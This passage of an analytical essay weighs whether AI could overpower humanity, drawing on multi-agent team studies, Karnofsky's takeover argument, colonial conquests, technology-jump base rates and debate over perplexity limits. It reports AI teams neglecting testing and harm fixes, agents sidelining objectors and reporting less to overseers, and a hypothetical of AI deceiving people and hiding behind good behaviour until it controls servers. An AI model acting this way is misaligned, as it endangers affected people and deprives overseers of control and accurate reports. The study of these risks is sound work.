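A much larger example from 2026 is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The effort began on September 1 and OpenAI announced the proof a week later, so together the agents could have done up to about 190 years of continuous work. TechSpot reports that groups of agents pursued different approaches. But OpenAI gave no comparison with a single agent, so it is unclear how many of the 10,000 the proof needed.

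### Teams that check less

A larger workforce can also be less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

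The teams' programs caught a much smaller share of cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Claude Opus 4.6. Team members mostly kept to their own parts. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, or to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, which supports the explanation that responsibility had become diffuse.

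That explanation fits less well for a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation. The gap there was 3 to 17 points, and these behaviors consistently explained part of it for only one model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the first task and the smallest on the second, so its behavior in one team was a poor guide to its behavior in another. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had the authority to fix any part of the program.

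Teams can also sideline members that object. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated consultancy in which some agents refused to work on an unethical proposal, and the others stopped emailing them and carried on. As Zarov and colleagues trained their organization, its members kept refusing to take harmful actions themselves but reported less to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. A company that had carefully tested one copy would therefore know less than it might think about how 100,000 copies would behave together.

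### Karnofsky's argument from numbers to power

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks human-level AI could overpower humanity through population and resources alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate to overthrow people, and asks whether they would win.

He points out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or do AI research that let them run more copies on the computers they already had.

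Karnofsky responds to the obvious objections. AI systems have no bodies, but they could pay, deceive or threaten people into helping them, and could operate robots remotely. People could switch off the servers, but the AI systems might behave well until they had secured servers that people couldn't reach. Competition between companies would provide a balance of power only if their AI systems did not cooperate with each other.

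OpenAI's run allows a rough check on his numbers. If it cost $5 million and all 10,000 agents worked for the full week, each agent cost about $3 an hour. At that rate, 300 million agents would cost about $8 trillion a year, more than any company could pay. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued for five years, the bill would be about $8 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. Running hundreds of millions of copies is therefore implausible in 2026 but might become plausible within five years.

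His argument depends more on his assumption about coordination. He assumes that the copies would share a wish to take over and be able to organize secretly. Wang and colleagues' teams already did worse with 100 members than with 64. However, copies that think alike might choose the same plan without discussing it. Their similarity would also be a weakness, because an attack that worked on one might work on all of them.

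### Conquest without a difference in intelligence

Small groups have gained power over much larger ones without any biological advantage in intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men in 1532 when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca for Portugal in 1511 with about 1,200 men.

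In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall emphasizes disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel weapons. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed its new ruler. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies joined the final siege, so the Spaniards were a small part of the force that won. The Incas had just fought a civil war.

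Jared Diamond points out in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that writing also helped the Spaniards by giving them access to a large store of other people's experience. Pizarro could follow Cortés's example of seizing a ruler, while Atahualpa apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Pooled experience is also on Genewein and colleagues' list of advantages.

The Portuguese had no comparable help from disease, and some of their opponents had guns. Their main advantage was heavily armed ships, which let them choose where to fight. They gained ports and control of some sea routes, but not of the large states inland. A lead in one kind of ability can therefore give real but limited power.

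Some opponents caught up. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and China copied Portuguese cannon. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted the Spaniards' horses, drove the Spaniards out of much of the region after 1598, and stayed independent until the late nineteenth century. These opponents could understand and use what their enemies had, if they survived long enough to learn.

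These cases support Karnofsky's view that overpowering people doesn't require a superior kind of mind. They are weaker evidence that AI would succeed in doing so. The conquerors arrived with their own weapons, whereas AI systems run on computers that people own and supply with electricity. The systems would need human allies at first, as Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, and those allies might change sides.

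But AI could have a much larger speed advantage than the Spaniards had. At 50 times human speed, each copy could do a century's worth of thinking in the two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of the Aztec capital.

A gap in power therefore requires only a lead that the weaker side can't close in time, not a gap in understanding. Such a lead need not be a qualitative divide, because the weaker side might have closed it with a few more years. Atahualpa seems never to have received a report of what Cortés had done in Mexico, but he would have had no trouble understanding one.

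## Past technologies and past forecasts: how much confidence the record allows

Anyone who predicts a qualitative divide between humans and AI has only one precedent, the divide between humans and other animals. Pizarro could plan from a single precedent because his situation was similar to it, but it is much less clear how similar the AI case is to the animal one. The histories of technology and of AI forecasting supply many more cases, but they mostly concern how fast things change.

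### One divide in one case

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a chance from very few trials. If something happened in *s* out of *n* trials, his rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

One divide in one trial gives 2/3, so the next large increase in intelligence would probably bring a divide too.

The rule starts by treating every underlying rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one success in one trial, it gives a 95% chance that the rate is between 16% and 99%, so 2/3 is the average of a very wide range. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Crows, elephants and octopuses all became clever without a divide like ours forming between them and other animals. Someone who counted 20 clever lineages, including humans, and found a divide only in the human one would get 2/22, or 9%.

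Either way, the rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample, and human evolution is not one. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. Such intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it evolved. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

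Shulman and Bostrom do not discuss divides, but the same reasoning applies. If a species has to cross a divide before it can ask about divides, it will find one behind it whether they are common or rare. Bayes' rule shows how little it learns from this:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if divides are common ÷ chance of the evidence if they are rare)

Suppose a divide occurs either in 90% of the lineages that grow more intelligent ("common") or in 1% of them ("rare"), and the two seem equally likely at first. Finding a divide in a lineage picked at random would multiply the odds of "common" by 90, raising its probability from 50% to 99%. But a species that could ask the question only if its own lineage had a divide was certain to find one there in either case, so the finding leaves the probability at 50%.

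Some species might ask such questions without having crossed a divide, because they improved slowly alongside close relatives. If divides are rare but 80% of the species that ask have still crossed one, the odds rise by a factor of 1.25, and the probability goes from 50% to 56%.

Not everyone accepts this way of reasoning, which treats you as a random pick from all the observers who exist. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, adds that your existence favors hypotheses with more observers like you. It therefore strongly favors worlds where human-level intelligence evolves easily, even against very strong contrary evidence, which some people find hard to accept. It also would not help much here, because human-level intelligence could evolve easily without there being a second divide above it.

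### Evidence that escapes the selection effect

Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they needn't find that other animals did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Since then, octopuses have separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows became clever on another branch, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a primitive nervous system to a brain like a crow's.

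These animals stop short of human ability, so they provide no evidence about the last step. Humans became the dominant toolmakers and wiped out many other species, which may have prevented a second species from taking that step. The fact that only one living species has taken it therefore doesn't show that the step is rare.

The time at which humans appeared is some evidence about the last step. Robin Hanson imagined a person with one hour to open several locks by trial and error. If some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour, the rare people who succeed will have spent about equally long on each of those, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. A "hard step" in evolution is like one of those locks, because it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Humans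 appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable time, so with seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of planets with intelligent life would have produced it this early. With dozens of hard steps, our early arrival would be very surprising.

In the model, hard steps also fall at random times over a planet's history. If there were seven in 4.4 billion years and the last one produced humans, the chance that another fell within the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split is below 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step separates humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If so, most of the changes since that ancestor came from ordinary evolution, and AI developers are less likely to need a long series of lucky discoveries to reproduce them. But this is evidence about how hard it is to reach the human level, and a second divide would be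 above that level.

### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A jump of 10 to 100 years counted as moderate, and one of more than 100 years as large. Of 38 trends from 21 case studies, 20 had at least a moderate jump and 15 had a large one.

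Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends and found ten events that caused large, clear jumps and five that caused moderate, clear ones. Another 48 events departed from some trend by at least ten years, but AI Impacts did not count those jumps as robust.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold, show how much the apparent size of a jump in progress can depend on how people extend the earlier trend. From 1911 to 1973, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero, or about 0.3 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record from about 35 degrees to 93. That was a large jump, equal to about 190 years of progress, if the earlier trend is extended as a straight line, but a moderate one of about 35 years if an exponential curve is drawn through the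 1911 and 1973 records.

The choice of what to measure can matter even more. The Hiroshima bomb released about 3,400 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, an enormous jump given that no chemical explosive of the time had even twice TNT's energy. But five months earlier, 279 American bombers had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with firebombs, roughly as many as died at Hiroshima. So deaths per aircraft jumped hugely, but deaths per raid did not. Similarly, the number of theorems AI proves each month could jump while its share of office work rises smoothly.

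The atomic bomb also shows that a huge jump does not have to create a qualitative divide. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans.

A base rate from these trends (15 of 38, or 39%) would be too high, because AI Impacts picked trends that it thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. A forum post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, used a different sample of 50 technologies and found 12 with big jumps. The post's guess is that a third of these would count as large and clear under AI Impacts' stricter method. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the post adds that even this might be too high.

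Both percentages cover a technology's whole recorded history. If that history were a century long, an 8% chance of a large jump would average less than 1% per decade. So without specific evidence about AI, we should not expect a large jump in any particular period of a few years.

Measuring jumps in years also suits slow technologies better than fast ones. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days, so ten years of progress at that rate would be a 250-million-fold increase. A tenfold rise overnight would be obvious to everyone, but it equals only about 14 months of progress, too little to count even as a moderate jump. AI could therefore change the world abruptly without producing a discontinuity as AI Impacts defines it.

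AI Impacts once reviewed the arguments that AGI is more prone to jumps than other technologies, and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so." It is reasonable to give those arguments more weight now that AI, unlike ships and explosives, speeds up its own development. But a base rate of 8% is still a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of a jump.

### Forecasts that were too slow

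AI forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the table, FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test.

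| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

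Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the other forecasters. Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

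Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic output by now. AI progress was only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development.

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd attributes many of his misses to this uncertainty. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also assumed that test scores rise by equal amounts each year. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one year, the equivalent rise in a later year may be from 10% to 20%, but he would have expected 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

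Because so many of the errors share a cause, they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. They don't justify concluding that forecasters will always underestimate the speed of progress, especially now that many have adjusted their forecasts.

Even a consistent bias of this kind would not be evidence for a divide. The forecasts were about when AI would reach certain scores on tests that people wrote, and reaching 94% three years early shows the same ability as reaching it on time. David Deutsch could accept every outcome in the table and still hold that minds have no higher level to reach. Fast progress is about as likely with a divide ahead as without one, so by Bayes' rule it should leave the odds of a divide about the same.

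The errors do matter for timing. If a divide exists, it may come sooner than people expect. Anyone who rules it out for the next 20 years is relying on a kind of forecast that has recently done badly.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If past cases can't settle whether a divide lies ahead, people could still try to detect one as they approach it, as Fermi's group did with its pile. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested something to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Its logarithm is the loss that appears in scaling laws:

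log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A log-perplexity of 0.70 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%.

Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), predicts "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

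Models could pass through Pachocki's range very quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the scores that OpenAI published after testing 13 models on its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about 47 days at the new one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced this apparent speed-up. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

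### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

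凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that he compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's own index of general ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz likewise notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

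Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this effect for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best scores did, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, and it might slow progress less than that because companies would put more effort into the second stage.

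Kaplan counts that shift as another drawback, since he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing AI that acts against people's intentions. His remaining objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model in ways that worsen its loss but not its abilities.

Comparing different companies' models by their loss is difficult even when nobody cheats. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 1.4 per word. If one uses two fragments per word and the other two and a half, their losses per fragment are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second looks far more advanced. Measuring loss per word would fix this, so it is a smaller problem than leaving out half of the training.

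Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

### What a measure would have to show

Perplexity has no known critical value, unlike the quantity that Fermi's group tracked. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki extrapolated his range from recent progress, without a theory of why anything should change there. Companies can use the range to decide when to be careful, but they would not know what change to expect.

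A measure also has to include people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next fragment of text than even quite small language models, which could do very little useful work. So a model can be far better than humans in perplexity without any sign of a qualitative divide. Other tests have a similar problem. If an AI scores 94% and a mathematician 40%, the AI is ahead today, but the scores don't show whether the mathematician could catch up with ten more years or a hundred colleagues.

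Kaplan's additional measures could help detect a jump in ability or a growing gap in power, but not a gap in understanding. To detect that, researchers could sample AI's discoveries each year and record what share specialists can explain and extend after one, two and five years, with all the help AI can give. If specialists worked through half of the remaining discoveries each year, only about 3% would be left after five years. If they got through 60% and then made no progress for a decade, a gap in understanding would be a serious possibility. This measure would give no early warning, however, because the AI that made the discoveries would be long out of date by the time anyone could tell a permanent stall from a slow start.
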